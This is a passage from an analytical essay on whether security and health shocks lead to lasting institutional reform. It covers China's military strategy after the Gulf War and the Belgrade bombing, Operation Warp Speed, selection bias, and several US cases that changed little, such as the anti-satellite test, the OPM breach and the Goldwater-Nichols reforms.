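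| | Party leaders divided | Party leaders united |
|---|---|---|
| No major shift in warfare | No change expected, but Mao imposed a new strategy in 1964 | Minor changes in 1960, 1988, 2004 and 2014 |
| Major shift in warfare | No real change in 1977 | Major changes in 1956, 1980 and 1993 |

The first condition explains why China changed course at a time when Jiang called its regional security environment the "best ever". The second comes from how the party controls the PLA. Senior officers are also senior party members, so a united leadership can trust them to write strategy without much supervision. When party leaders are fighting one another, officers are drawn in or spend their time proving their loyalty.

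In June 1989, the PLA killed protesters in and around Tiananmen Square in Beijing. Party conservatives blamed Deng's economic reforms for the unrest. The army investigated its own officers, found that 111 had breached discipline and court-martialed 21 people. In a new campaign, soldiers were told to be "forever qualified politically". General Yang Baibing, who ran the PLA's political department, and his half-brother Yang Shangkun, China's president, reshuffled personnel on a large scale and antagonized the more professional commanders.

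Deng won the argument over reform in the summer of 1992. A party congress that October endorsed a "socialist market economy", and Deng removed the Yang brothers from their military posts. Zhang Wannian, the new chief of the general staff, then formed a group to decide whom China would fight, where, in what kind of war, and how. The new commission held a two-day symposium in early December, and Zhang's group finished its report on December 31. Jiang announced the guidelines 685 days after the Gulf War ceasefire but only 87 days after the congress closed.

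The timing supports Fravel, and so does the 1980 change in strategy. The Soviet Union had threatened China's northern border since 1969, and from 1974 General Su Yu warned that China's plan to retreat and lure the invader inland would be ruinous against modern tanks. The 1973 Arab-Israeli War had shown how fast and deadly armored attacks had become. But the PLA kept the old plan until Deng had defeated his rival Hua Guofeng.

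Party unity is hard to measure, as Fravel acknowledges, and it's easier to recognize once leaders have acted. Its effect in 1992 is also hard to separate from that of the new commanders, who arrived at the same time and had already studied high-technology war. Officers kept learning while the top leaders were divided. The general staff sent the commission a report on the Gulf War in 1991 and another on China's security in January 1992. Most of the plan was ready before the politics allowed anyone to adopt it, much as Kingdon would expect.

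Lai puts more weight on Taiwan, the self-governing island that China claims. In his account, the leadership saw the island's movement toward formal independence as an imminent threat, and the Soviet collapse had deprived China of a counterweight to Washington. This is hard to reconcile with the "best ever" environment, but Jiang's speech contained both ideas, and it named preventing Taiwanese independence as the focus of military effort. Taiwan probably determined where the PLA prepared to fight, while the Gulf War had more influence on how it planned to fight.

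### The bombing of the Belgrade embassy

On May 7, 1999, during NATO's air war against Yugoslavia, an American B-2 bomber hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade with guided bombs. The attack killed three Chinese journalists (Columbia Journalism Review) and injured more than 20 other people. American officials said they had meant to hit a Yugoslav arms procurement office. An official quoted in Nautilus Institute's *NAPSNet Daily Report 11 May, 1999* (1999) described the error as "the right address applied to the wrong building". The CIA had the correct address but located it wrongly on a map.

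Chinese leaders doubted this, partly because they thought so highly of American intelligence and weapons. Wikipedia's *United States bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade* describes a 2002 survey of 28 Chinese security experts, in which 16 thought the bombing was intentional, though 14 of those did not suspect President Clinton. There is no public proof that anyone ordered an attack on the embassy, but the belief could affect policy even if it was mistaken.

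The bombing also gave Chinese officers a close look at American weapons. South China Morning Post's *How the 1999 Belgrade embassy bombing by US was a 'wake-up' call* quotes a Chinese military commentator who recalls that the PLA was impressed by bombs that went through several floors to the basement. He says the PLA gave priority to better air defenses. But Dreyer, a political scientist who studied Chinese officers' debates about the war, found that they disagreed considerably about how to modernize.

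Jiang took the bombing as evidence that China lacked ways to pressure the United States in a crisis. In *CLM Insights Interview with Fiona S. Cunningham*, Cunningham, who has written a book on the subject, calls this a "leverage deficit." By her account, Jiang told the PLA to search urgently for more leverage but did not say which weapons he wanted. Zhang Wannian, by then a vice chairman of the commission, passed on the order. Small groups of officers studied the Kosovo war and sent recommendations to Jiang, who approved them.

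The officers had few good options. Zhu Guangya, a senior nuclear scientist, doubted that threatening to use nuclear weapons first would work against another nuclear power. Building conventional forces able to defeat the United States would take decades and cost too much. The PLA settled on accurate conventional missiles, anti-satellite weapons, and cyberattacks, which could do serious damage at long range and be available relatively soon. Cunningham calls this "strategic substitution" because such weapons took the place of both nuclear threats and a conventional victory.

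### What is known about Project 995

The weapons effort that followed the bombing is known as the 995 Plan or Project 995, apparently after the month of the attack. Much of the English-language account comes from Tai Ming Cheung, a specialist on China's defense industry, and his colleagues. The Strategy Bridge's *杀手锏 and 跨越发展*, whose title means "trump cards" and "leapfrog development", summarizes their findings. After the bombing, the commission reportedly decided at an emergency meeting to speed up work on *shashoujian*, or "assassin's mace" weapons, which exploit a stronger opponent's weaknesses. Jiang reportedly said that China should develop whatever the enemy feared most.

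The evidence is much stronger for some parts of this account than for others:

| Claim | Basis | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| Leaders ordered faster work on weapons aimed at American weaknesses | Zhang Wannian's biography, published by the PLA's own press in 2011 | Good, though the biography is a friendly source written years later |
| A secret program called the 995 Plan existed | Cheung and colleagues' research in Chinese sources | Good |
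| The program produced the DF-21D, a ballistic missile meant to hit aircraft carriers | A 2012 talk in Shenzhen whose text is no longer online | Weak |
| China would not have built these weapons without the bombing | Inference from the order of events | Very weak |

China has never published a list of the program's projects. Analysts can see which weapons appeared in the following years, but they cannot tell from this which ones Project 995 started, which it only paid for, and which would have arrived at the same time without it. The program began as an emergency response, but the group in charge of it still existed more than fifteen years later, in December 2014, when it was last known to have met.

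### How much did 1999 change?

There is a good case that the bombing only sped up changes China was already pursuing. Zhang Wannian had called for "assassin's maces" in December 1992, at the symposium that prepared the new guidelines. He also wanted "fists", meaning naval, air and missile units that could reach a crisis quickly. When he passed on Jiang's order in 1999, he was promoting an idea he had held for more than six years.

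The Taiwan Strait crisis of 1995–96 had pushed China in the same direction. When China tried to intimidate Taiwan with missile tests and military exercises, the United States sent aircraft carriers to the area, and China had no suitable way to respond. The Strategy Bridge's *Not a "New Era"* traces part of the decision to build carrier-killing missiles to this episode. By January 1996 the PLA had also finished a five-year plan with heavy investment in conventional missiles, according to Cunningham.

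The Arms Control Association's *Under the Nuclear Shadow*, a review of Cunningham's book, treats the crisis and the bombing as separate turning points. The bombing probably mattered more for space and cyber weapons, whose coercive uses the PLA was promoting around 2000, than for missiles, which already had funding and plans. It also led Jiang to order officers directly to hurry. Because the PLA had to choose its investments carefully at the time, his order could decide which projects went ahead.

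The official budget gives only modest support to the idea of a sharp break, because growth did not speed up until the second budget after the bombing and slowed again two years later. CNA, an American defense research center, wrote in 2000 that China's defense budget had been growing by 12 to 13 percent a year and that annual increases might be a few percentage points higher from 2001 to 2005. China announced increases of 12.7 percent for 2000, the first budget after the bombing, 17.7 percent for 2001, 17.6 percent for 2002 and 9.6 percent for 2003.

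Some of the extra money also compensated the PLA for the businesses Jiang had ordered it to give up in 1998. But the published figures left out spending on foreign weapons and perhaps much of the money for secret programs, so they may understate the response. Some officials wanted to give defense a higher priority, but senior leaders decided at their summer retreat in August 1999 to keep economic growth first.

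CNA found that most Chinese security analysts came out of a long debate over Kosovo convinced that the United States would use force if the PLA attacked Taiwan. The 1993 guidelines had required the PLA to prepare for a high-technology war, and its planners now had good reason to assume they would be fighting Americans.

### Structural change came last

Joint operations required some officers to give up command of troops, which adopting new weapons did not. By the end of the 1990s, China had seven military regions dominated by the army and four powerful general departments. A regional commander who wanted to use ships and aircraft in a single campaign needed authority that the navy and air force held.

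The fourth department, the General Armaments Department, was the main new institution of the decade. The commission created it in 1998 to strengthen weapons design and procurement. This reorganization came seven years after the Gulf War and a year before the Belgrade bombing, so the bombing cannot have caused it. Project 995 could rely on an existing procurement body.

In 2004 the heads of the navy, air force and missile force joined the commission, which weakened the army's hold on it. The structure below them stayed much the same. Xi Jinping, who had become party leader in 2012, said in December 2013 that the PLA had explored joint command but that "problems have not been fundamentally resolved".

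The large reorganization began in November 2015. Xi replaced the seven regions with five theater commands, each meant to direct all the services in its area, and broke up the four departments into fifteen smaller bodies under the commission. He gave the army its own headquarters, raised the missile force to a full service and cut 300,000 troops. He also created a Strategic Support Force for space, cyber and electronic warfare. The theater commands opened in February 2016, almost 25 years after the Gulf War. No new shift in warfare prompted the reorganization. Fravel thinks the PLA adopted its 2014 guidelines mainly to justify changes Xi already wanted.

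Party control had made several earlier steps easier. Jiang could approve a strategy or a secret weapons program without public hearings or legislative votes, and no military service could appeal to an independent congress as the US Navy did in 1946. Once the leadership agreed, rewriting the country's military strategy took three months.

The party's trust in its generals helped them change strategy much more than it helped them reorganize the PLA's own departments, because it left them in charge of the organizations they would have to break up. The officers who wrote the 1993 guidelines could call for joint operations, but dissolving the general departments required a party leader willing to use his own authority. This qualifies the dispute between Posen and Rosen, because officers led the change in strategy while a civilian forced the change in command. The 23-year delay between the guidelines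 and the theater commands was not unusually long, since Congress took 39 years to get from the National Security Act to the Goldwater-Nichols Act.

In April 2024 Xi dissolved the Strategic Support Force, a little over eight years after founding it, which shows that a leader who can create organizations by order can also abolish them that way. He divided its space, cyber and information network work among three separate forces directly under the commission and kept the five theater commands.

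## Emergency programs that do not last: Operation Warp Speed

Operation Warp Speed, the US program to develop and supply COVID-19 vaccines, lasted about nineteen months. The officials who set it up in 2020 intended it to be temporary. The first two vaccines it backed came into use less than a year after scientists sequenced the virus. The government did not create a new agency for the program, although COVID-19 had killed more than 830,000 Americans by the start of 2022, far more than Pearl Harbor and September 11 combined.

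### Two departments and a memorandum

President Trump introduced the program on May 15, 2020, 63 days after he declared a national emergency. He compared it to the Manhattan Project. "That means big and that means fast," he said, according to Bloomberg Law's *Trump Introduces ‘Warp Speed’ Leaders to Hasten Covid-19 Vaccine* (2020). Moncef Slaoui, who had run GlaxoSmithKline's vaccine business, became chief adviser. General Gustave Perna, the head of the Army's supply command, became chief operating officer.

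The program's legal basis was a June memorandum between the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) and the Defense Department. According to GAO's *HHS and DOD Transitioned Vaccine Responsibilities to HHS* (2022), the original end date was January 31, 2021, but the departments extended it twice. The two secretaries were joint chairmen. Hundreds of health officials worked on the program from their own agencies, and by September 2021 the armed forces had lent it 76 people. No department permanently lost staff, money or authority, so none had as much reason to resist as the services had when McElroy proposed ARPA.

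### Six vaccines of three types

Slaoui's team wanted vaccines with promising early data that could enter large trials between July and November 2020. Each company also had to show that it could make more than 100 million doses by mid-2021. The team chose six candidates, two of each of three types:

- An mRNA vaccine carries genetic instructions that cells use to make the virus's spike protein, which the immune system then learns to attack.
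- A viral-vector vaccine delivers similar instructions inside a harmless virus.
- A protein vaccine contains the spike protein itself.

The first two types promised speed but had little or no record in licensed vaccines, while companies had made protein vaccines for years.

A company normally tests a vaccine in stages and waits for each result before paying for the next. GAO's *Operation Warp Speed* (2021) describes how companies in the program overlapped these stages and began large-scale manufacturing during the trials. The overlap mostly risked money rather than patients' safety. Every company still collected safety data from a small group before starting a large trial, and the first two authorizations followed about two months of monitoring after the second dose.

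The government ordered 100 million doses from each company before any vaccine had authorization. The terms come from GAO's *Efforts to Increase Vaccine Availability and Perspectives on Initial Implementation* (2021), and the last column shows the position in January 2022:

| Company | Type | First production award | When the government paid | US authorization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pfizer | mRNA | $1.95 billion | On delivery, after authorization | December 11, 2020 |
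| Moderna | mRNA | $1.2 billion | As work progressed | December 18, 2020 |
| Janssen | Viral vector | $1 billion | As work progressed | February 27, 2021 |
| AstraZeneca | Viral vector | $1.2 billion | As work progressed | None |
| Novavax | Protein | $1.6 billion | As work progressed | None |
| Sanofi | Protein | $1.8 billion | As work progressed | None |

Pfizer carried the risk of failure itself and charged $19.50 a dose. Moderna charged $12.25, plus $3 for winning authorization by the end of January 2021, but HHS had also given it $430 million for trials and other development. Spread over the first 100 million doses, that funding brings Moderna's price to $19.55 a dose. The government paid about the same for both vaccines at first, but it paid Moderna much of the money before knowing whether the vaccine worked.

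The companies kept their technology. Five of the six agreed to license another manufacturer to supply the government if they chose to stop production. Pfizer refused, and unlike the other five, it did not allow federal officials into its factories.

### Priority orders

The Defense Production Act, which Congress passed in 1950 during the Korean War, lets the government require companies to fill its orders before those of other customers. Officials gave this priority to their contracts with all six vaccine companies. By December 2020 they had also given it to 18 contracts for supplies the companies needed. Manufacturers had trouble getting materials, and one plant was waiting four to twelve weeks for items that before the pandemic had usually shipped within a week.

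A priority order shifts a shortage from one buyer to another. Horizon Therapeutics ran short of its drug for thyroid eye disease for several months because vaccine orders had displaced it at a contractor's factory. Officials also used slower but less disruptive methods. The Army Corps of Engineers oversaw factory expansions, the State Department sped up visas for foreign technicians, and the program asked for 16 military personnel to work in quality control until two plants could hire their own staff.

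### Why pay for six?

Suppose that each candidate has a 40 percent chance of working in time and that the candidates succeed or fail independently. The chance that all of them fail is 0.6 multiplied by itself once for each candidate, so it falls quickly:

| Number of candidates | Chance that at least one works | Added by the last candidate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 40 points |
| 2 | 64% | 24 points |
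| 3 | 78% | 14 points |
| 6 | 95% | 3 points |

If the sixth candidate costs $2 billion and adds 3.1 percentage points to the chance of success, it is worth funding only when a working vaccine is worth more than about $64 billion. A vaccine that ended the emergency even slightly sooner was worth far more than that, since Congress had approved over $2 trillion in March 2020 in relief for a few months of the pandemic. The first awards for all six candidates, including development, came to an estimated $12.8 billion. Extra candidates would also supply extra doses if several worked.

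Vaccine candidates do not fail independently, so backing several types mattered. Suppose each type of vaccine has a 60 percent chance of being workable against the virus, and each candidate of a workable type has a two-in-three chance of success. Each candidate then has a 40 percent chance overall. Six candidates of one type give just under a 60 percent chance of at least one success, while two candidates of each of three types give a 90 percent chance. Some shared risk remained in the program because all six vaccines targeted the same spike protein.

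Just over half of the money in the first production awards went to the three companies that still had no US authorization in January 2022. This looks wasteful only in hindsight, since nobody knew in mid-2020 which companies would succeed. The two protein vaccines, the only candidates of a proven type, turned out to be among the slowest.

### Doses promised and delivered

The official goal was 300 million doses, "with the initial doses available by January 2021". Some reports gave a stricter goal; CIDRAP's *Trump taps new team to develop, deploy COVID-19 vaccine*, for example, described a plan to distribute all 300 million by January. The program met the official deadline for initial doses, since Americans received the first shots on December 14, 2020. But the companies had released only 63.7 million doses by January 31, far short of the stricter goal.

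Pfizer and Moderna had contracted to provide 200 million doses by the end of March. By March 29, releases had reached 226 million doses, including some from Janssen. By September, the government had acquired more than 673 million doses, enough to fully vaccinate 373 million people.

Vaccinating people went less smoothly. In *Explaining Operation Warp Speed* (2020), HHS promised to build plans and infrastructure for distribution before any vaccine was approved. Yet when vaccination began, state officials often did not know how many doses they would receive or when. The program could pay six companies to make vaccine, but distribution depended on 64 state, territorial and local health authorities that it did not run. By March 27, 2021, providers had reported giving 147.8 million of the 180.6 million doses distributed.

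The program also cost more than its organizers had announced. The American Hospital Association's *Administration announces initiative to speed development, distribution of COVID-19 vaccines* (2020) described it as a $10 billion partnership. By September 2021 the two departments had committed at least $29.8 billion, partly because they kept buying doses, and their contracts covered 1.7 billion doses.

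### How much credit belongs to the program

Operation Warp Speed contributed least to Pfizer's vaccine, the first to win authorization. The U.S. government put no money into its development, and Pfizer did its own manufacturing. Pfizer's partner, BioNTech, had support from the German government. The American order guaranteed a large sale, and priority ratings helped Pfizer get supplies, but the vaccine would probably have reached regulators at about the same time without them.

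Moderna was a much smaller company and had never brought a product to market, so federal money mattered more. Even so, the first human trials of a COVID-19 vaccine had begun by the end of March 2020, and HHS signed its development agreement with Moderna in April. Operation Warp Speed took over this work and added a production contract in August. The program probably contributed most clearly by increasing the number of doses available in the first half of 2021.

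Neither mRNA vaccine would have been ready in 2020 without years of earlier research. DARPA had awarded Moderna up to $24.6 million in 2013 to develop its mRNA technology. Federal and university scientists working on a related coronavirus had also learned how to hold the spike protein in the shape that best trains the immune system, and both vaccines used that method. The 210 days between Trump's announcement and the first authorization therefore understate how long a government would need to get a vaccine starting from nothing.

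### What remained

The Biden administration stopped using the name Operation Warp Speed in January 2021 but kept the partnership until the end of that year. Military officers then handed their work to HHS. Each health official watched an officer do the job for about a month, and then the two swapped places. HHS assessed its staffing in seven areas and found it sufficient in three. In the other four, which included supply and security, GAO found no strategy for filling the gaps. HHS disagreed, saying it had completed its assessments, but completing them did not provide the missing staff. The Defense Department agreed to keep helping with purchases until at least September 2023.

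The work went to a new office inside HHS's preparedness agency, now called the Administration for Strategic Preparedness and Response (ASPR). Officials would not say whether the office was permanent. In January 2022 GAO put HHS's leadership of health emergencies on its high-risk list because of failings that, RISE reported, began years before COVID-19. ASPR has survived, and in October 2026 it was recruiting outside experts for two advisory committees (ASPR, *HHS Seeks Experts to Help Strengthen the Nation’s Health Preparedness*, 2026).

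The main new institution was the White House Office of Pandemic Preparedness and Response Policy. Congress created it in a law that President Biden signed on December 29, 2022, which was 1,021 days after the declaration of a national emergency. The office coordinated other agencies' work, including the response to bird flu. It was always small. TIME counted 18 staff in January 2025, more than half of whom were leaving with Biden.

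By mid-2025 the pandemic preparedness office was empty. In July 2026 the Trump administration appointed Sara Brenner, a health official, to lead it, and she was its only staff member, according to NOTUS's *The White House Is Back in the Pandemic Preparedness Game. Barely*. A former official told NOTUS that nobody could run such an office "as an army of one". The White House replied that three of its policy councils were handling preparedness together. ABC News' *What to know about acting FDA Commissioner Dr. Sara Brenner* (2026) reported that on November 30 the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., chose Brenner as acting head of the Food and Drug Administration. That job would leave her little time for the preparedness office.

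Congress never created a national COVID commission. Senators had proposed one modeled on the 9/11 Commission, but negotiators dropped it from the law that founded the preparedness office. Philip Zelikow, who had directed the 9/11 Commission's staff, had gathered a group of experts to prepare for an official inquiry. The group published its own findings in 2023, but it had no power to compel testimony. House committees investigated under each party in turn, and their reports divided along party lines.

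The research base has also shrunk. In August 2025 HHS announced that it was ending 22 mRNA vaccine projects worth nearly $500 million. Kennedy argued that mRNA vaccines protect poorly against upper respiratory infections such as COVID-19 and flu. They do prevent severe illness better than infection, which is a fair reason to look for better vaccines. But the main advantage of mRNA in 2020 was speed, which is a reason to keep it as an option for emergencies.

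### The right tool or a wasted shock?

A temporary program suited the job because the United States had little reason to keep generals running the supply chain once it had enough vaccine for its adults. A new agency would have required a statute and probably caused a long fight over who would lose work to it. Congress took almost three years to create even an office of about twenty people.

Most of the evidence about what happened afterwards supports the argument that the United States wasted the shock. The next emergency program will need people who can negotiate such contracts, factories with spare capacity, and research that is already well advanced. It would also benefit from an agreed account of what went wrong in 2020. The government could have kept all of these even after closing Operation Warp Speed.

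A permanent vaccine agency might not have kept them either. The preparedness office exists by statute, yet an administration left it empty. Unlike ARPA after it lost its space programs, the office had no large budget or projects of its own and mainly coordinated agencies that controlled the money. Operation Warp Speed was the most successful part of the American response, but it had few committed defenders because many Republicans had turned against COVID-19 vaccines and Democrats had little wish to honor a Trump program.

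Britain formed a similar program, the Vaccine Taskforce, in April 2020. Soon led by the venture capitalist Kate Bingham, it ordered several types of vaccine before trials had finished. Britain gave its first authorized dose on December 8, 2020, six days before the United States. The government broke up the taskforce in 2022 and divided its work between a health agency and an office for the life sciences industry. It also let a private company take over a publicly funded vaccine manufacturing center. But it signed a ten-year agreement under which Moderna built an mRNA plant in Oxfordshire, and it opened a public inquiry with legal power to demand evidence.

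## Shocks that changed little

Even COVID-19 led to little lasting reorganization in the United States. Such outcomes are easy to overlook because people who study reform usually start from an existing institution and look back for the event that led to it. That method leaves out shocks that changed little, which makes shocks look more powerful than they are.

### Selection bias

Social scientists call this mistake selection bias. A researcher picks cases because they had a certain outcome, then treats whatever they share as its cause. Geddes (1990) gives an example in *How the Cases You Choose Affect the Answers You Get*. Scholars had noticed that governments in fast-growing countries such as Taiwan and South Korea tightly controlled workers, and concluded that this control helped growth. Labor repression accounted for 56 percent of the variation in growth among East Asian countries, but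 only 7 percent across a much larger sample of developing countries, where the relationship was slightly negative.

Geddes's other example is closer to security shocks. Theda Skocpol's *States and Social Revolutions* (1979) argued that foreign military pressure helped cause the French, Russian and Chinese revolutions. Geddes looked at Latin American countries with the kind of landowners and villages that Skocpol's theory required, and found eight cases in which one of them lost a war and was invaded or lost territory. Only Bolivia, defeated in 1935, had a revolution within twenty years. Mexico and Nicaragua had revolutions without a recent defeat. Geddes doesn't treat this as a refutation, since the countries were not a random sample. But someone who had studied only Bolivia would have thought defeat a powerful cause, and anyone who generalizes from Sputnik risks the same mistake.

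David Collier and James Mahoney, in *Insights and Pitfalls*, take the warning seriously but think misunderstandings have muddled some of the debate about it. Case studies are still useful because a detailed history can show how a shock led to a reform, even if it can't show how often shocks do so.

### Evidence from disasters and budgets

Birkland's *After Disaster* (1997) compares whole classes of disaster (earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents), including events that no reform followed. It uses news coverage and congressional testimony to measure how each event affected the agenda. Most of the events changed the agenda, but organized groups shaped what followed. Scientists and engineers used earthquakes to argue for safer buildings. Hurricanes had few such advocates, so Congress talked mostly about relief. After the Three Mile Island reactor accident of 1979, neither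 supporters nor opponents of nuclear power prevailed.

Budgets allow a broader test because they include the years in which nothing happened. *Explaining Punctuations* (Baumgartner and Epp, 2013) updated Baumgartner and Jones's earlier work with 3,581 annual changes in categories of US federal spending from 1947 to 2009. Most of the changes were tiny and a few were enormous, with far fewer of moderate size than a bell curve would produce. L-kurtosis, one measure of this shape, is 0.123 for a bell curve, but it was 0.571 for the whole budget and 0.622 for defense. *A general empirical law of public budgets* (Jones, Baumgartner and colleagues, 2009) found a similar pattern in many Western democracies, in both presidential and parliamentary systems.

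That article's title refers to a power law, a precise formula for how quickly changes become rarer as they get larger. In *How to Assess Power Law Behavior Using Stochastic Process Methods*, Fatke, Breunig and Jones (2020) warn that the graphs researchers usually use can mislead them about whether budgets follow a power law. A budget can still have many tiny changes and a few huge ones without following that formula.

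The high figure for defense reflects only part of the military budget. Baumgartner and Epp labeled the top and bottom 5 percent of all changes as extreme. Disaster relief and a residual category called "Military – Other" had 26 extreme changes each, while the Defense Department's accounts for personnel, operations, procurement and research had none. New presidents made no difference, since about 10 percent of changes were extreme both in their first budget year and afterwards.

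Neither budget data nor Birkland's disaster research shows when security agencies gain or lose authority. Congress can move 22 agencies into a new department without changing their spending much, and a list of budget changes does not link any change to a particular event. The disasters Birkland studied happened in public, were not caused by an enemy and recurred often enough to compare. Security shocks are rarer and partly secret, and officials often disagree about who caused them. Researchers therefore have to compare individual cases, including those in which a shock changed little.

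### The Tokyo sarin attack

On March 20, 1995, members of the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo released the nerve agent sarin on five Tokyo subway trains. They killed 14 people, the last of whom died in 2020, and injured thousands. The CIA had not been watching the cult. Senate investigators working for Sam Nunn found that it had kept an office in New York and bought equipment in the United States.

U.S. officials noticed the 1995 sarin attack on the Tokyo subway but never agreed that it revealed a lasting danger to Americans. In April, an American, Timothy McVeigh, killed 168 people in Oklahoma City with a truck bomb made largely of fertilizer, and attention shifted to domestic extremists. In May, Japanese police arrested the leader of Aum Shinrikyo, the cult responsible for the subway attack, which left no obvious enemy to organize against.

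The government responded to both attacks through existing agencies. In June President Clinton signed a directive that put the FBI in charge of responding to terrorism at home and FEMA in charge of dealing with the consequences. In 1996 Congress paid for training emergency workers in 120 cities, and the Marine Corps formed a unit of a few hundred people to handle chemical and biological attacks. No department lost authority, and the government did not adopt the larger changes that commissions proposed before September 2001.

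### Twelve years to a Space Force

On January 11, 2007, China destroyed one of its own satellites with a missile, its first successful test of this kind, according to the Congressional Research Service's *China's Anti-Satellite Weapon Test* (2007). The American armed forces depended on satellites for navigation, communications and missile warning. China was clearly responsible, and the debris made the test impossible to hide.

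The Bush administration said very little about China's anti-satellite test. DefenceTalk's *Lawmaker Faults US Response to Chinese Anti Satellite Test* reproduces Senator Jon Kyl's complaint that no cabinet official had made a public statement, Congress had scheduled no hearings, and the Pentagon had given no sign of revisiting its space budget. The Arms Control Association reported that an American ambassador told a disarmament conference in February that there was still "no arms race in space".

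Six years to the day before the Chinese test, a commission that Donald Rumsfeld had chaired until his nomination as defense secretary warned of a "Space Pearl Harbor". It proposed giving space more weight within the Air Force and suggested that a separate space corps might follow. But Rumsfeld spent most of his term on terrorism and Iraq, and when he left the Pentagon a few weeks before the test, the plan had no sponsor with direct access to the president.

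The Air Force, which ran most military space programs, was also an obstacle. In 2017 the House voted for a space corps, but the secretaries of defense and the Air Force opposed it and the Senate did not agree to it. President Trump took up the idea in 2018 and signed the law creating the Space Force on December 20, 2019, 4,726 days after the test. Congress kept the new service inside the Department of the Air Force, which limited the Air Force's loss.

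*A Political History of the United States Space Force* (Garretson, 2025) uses more than sixty interviews to trace the decision to create the Space Force through four administrations. Garretson concludes that China's growing capabilities created background pressure, while a network of Air University teachers, former officials, and congressional and White House staff kept the proposal alive through decades of failure and connected it to a president's agenda. He taught at Air University and campaigned for such a service, so he may overrate his colleagues' influence. The timing still supports his conclusion, since the threat was visible for more than a decade before a president adopted the plan.

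### Two thefts of information

In June 2015 the Office of Personnel Management, which handles the federal government's personnel records, revealed that intruders had stolen data on 4.2 million current and former employees. A month later it announced a second theft, of background-check files on 21.5 million people. These files covered debts, drug use and foreign contacts, information that a spy service could use to recruit or identify American officials.

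Officials privately blamed China, but the Obama administration never formally accused it. James Clapper, the director of national intelligence, called China the leading suspect and said the United States would have done the same thing if it could. His candor about espionage made the theft hard to present as an attack that required a new defense. Much of the anger fell on the personnel office, and its director resigned. The office's inspector general had recommended in November 2014 that it consider shutting down systems without valid security clearance.

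The government did eventually reorganize background checks. In April 2019, 1,420 days after the breach was first announced, Trump ordered their transfer to the Defense Department. Taking work from the personnel office was relatively easy because it was weak and discredited and had few allies. Other departments remained responsible for defending their own networks.

In December 2020 the security company FireEye discovered that intruders had hidden malicious code in updates to Orion, a network-management program made by SolarWinds. About 18,000 customers had installed the updates. The intruders, whom the United States later identified as Russia's foreign intelligence service, used the code to get into nine federal agencies and about a hundred companies. The secretary of state blamed Russia, but the next day President Trump played down the intrusion and suggested that China might be responsible.

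Congress had already passed the bill creating a national cyber director in the White House when the SolarWinds breach became public in December 2020. A commission had proposed the post that March. Congress spent the last weeks overriding Trump's veto, which he had issued for unrelated reasons. Because the law took effect on January 1, 2021, only 19 days after the breach became public, it can look like one of the fastest reorganizations on record.

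Congress had therefore already adopted the most prominent plan available, and nobody had another of similar size ready. President Biden issued an order in May 2021 that set stricter security standards for agencies and their software suppliers. The order also created a board to investigate major cyber incidents, beginning with SolarWinds. The board examined a different flaw first and never published a review of SolarWinds. The second Trump administration dismissed all its members in January 2025.

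### China's hypersonic test

In October 2021 the *Financial Times* reported that China had tested a nuclear-capable weapon that circled the earth before gliding toward its target at more than five times the speed of sound. The weapon missed by more than 30 kilometers. General Mark Milley, chairman of the Joint Chiefs, said he did not know whether this was "quite a Sputnik moment" but thought it was "very close to that", according to Axios' *Top general* (2021). In 2025 commentators also applied the term "Sputnik moment" to the Chinese AI company DeepSeek.

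Anyone with a suitable radio could hear Sputnik, but Americans learned of China's 2021 test from anonymous officials about two months later, and China said it had tested a reusable spacecraft. The United States had also been working on hypersonic weapons of its own since the early 2000s (Sayler 2024, *Hypersonic Weapons*). Twenty days before Milley's interview, soldiers in Washington State had received the first prototype equipment for an Army hypersonic missile (Bugos 2021, *U.S. Hypersonic Capabilities Advance*).

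Extra alarm could therefore bring more money to existing projects. Before the test, the Pentagon had requested $3.8 billion for hypersonic research for fiscal 2022, and it asked for $4.7 billion for the following year. Yet by early 2024 it had not made any of the weapons a "program of record", a status that normally means approved requirements and long-term funding plans. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) reports that the request reached $6.9 billion for fiscal 2025 and then fell to $3.9 billion for 2026.

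Officials also disagreed about what the test meant. Arms Control Association's *Pentagon to Speed Development of Hypersonic Weapons* quotes Frank Kendall, the secretary of the Air Force, warning in January 2022 against "mirror-imaging the potential threats". He argued that the United States had different targets from China's and might have cheaper ways to hit them. Defense News' *What should be the United States next move on hypersonic tech* (2022) describes him as a persistent voice of caution. Kendall was the civilian head of the service with most to gain, yet he was asking whether it needed the weapons, whereas the Pentagon's civilian leaders in 1957 had wanted a new agency.

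### Slow successes

A shock can seem to have changed little if the observer stops looking too soon. Geddes illustrates the risk of stopping early with the economist Albert Hirschman's study of inflation in Chile, which ended in 1961 after two years of unusually low inflation. Hirschman concluded that such countries would learn to control inflation, but it soon rose again. In 1985 an observer could have made the opposite mistake by concluding that the failed attempt to rescue American hostages in Iran had changed little.

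On April 25, 1980, commanders called off the mission to rescue American hostages in Iran because too few of their helicopters still worked. As the force prepared to leave a desert landing site, a helicopter struck a transport plane, and eight servicemen died. The services had never held a full rehearsal together. The Pentagon set up a small joint headquarters for such missions that December, but each service kept control of its own special forces and their budgets.

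On October 23, 1983, a truck bomb in Beirut killed 241 American servicemen, most of them Marines. An official inquiry found failures all along the chain of command, which ran through several headquarters in Europe. Two days after the bombing, American troops invaded the Caribbean island of Grenada, where some Army and Navy units could not talk to each other by radio.

By then a plan was circulating. General David Jones, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, had told Congress in February 1982 that the committee of service heads gave poor advice and that its chairman needed more authority. Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger opposed a major change, and the Navy fought it hard. The plan gained strong sponsors in the Senate in 1985, when Republican Barry Goldwater and Democrat Sam Nunn became the two leading members of the Armed Services Committee.

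President Reagan signed the Goldwater-Nichols Act on October 1, 1986, 2,350 days after the failed rescue and 1,074 days after the Beirut bombing. It made the chairman the president's principal military adviser and gave regional commanders clear authority over the forces assigned to them. It also normally required officers to serve in a joint post before promotion to general or admiral. Rosen would expect the promotion rule to matter most, because it gave ambitious officers a reason to work outside their own service.

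Special forces needed a separate law, an amendment by Nunn and Senator William Cohen that Reagan signed that November, about six and a half years after the failed rescue. It put the special forces of the Army, Navy and Air Force under a Special Operations Command with its own budget. Pentagon leaders had offered a weaker arrangement, so Congress specified the command's structure in the statute in unusual detail.

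| Shock | Part of the chain that was missing or weak | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Tokyo attack, 1995 | Agreement on the threat | Training and a division of duties |
| Anti-satellite test, 2007 | A sponsor, and a way past the Air Force | Space Force after 4,726 days |
| Personnel records, 2015 | Agreement on the threat | Transfer of background checks after 1,420 days |
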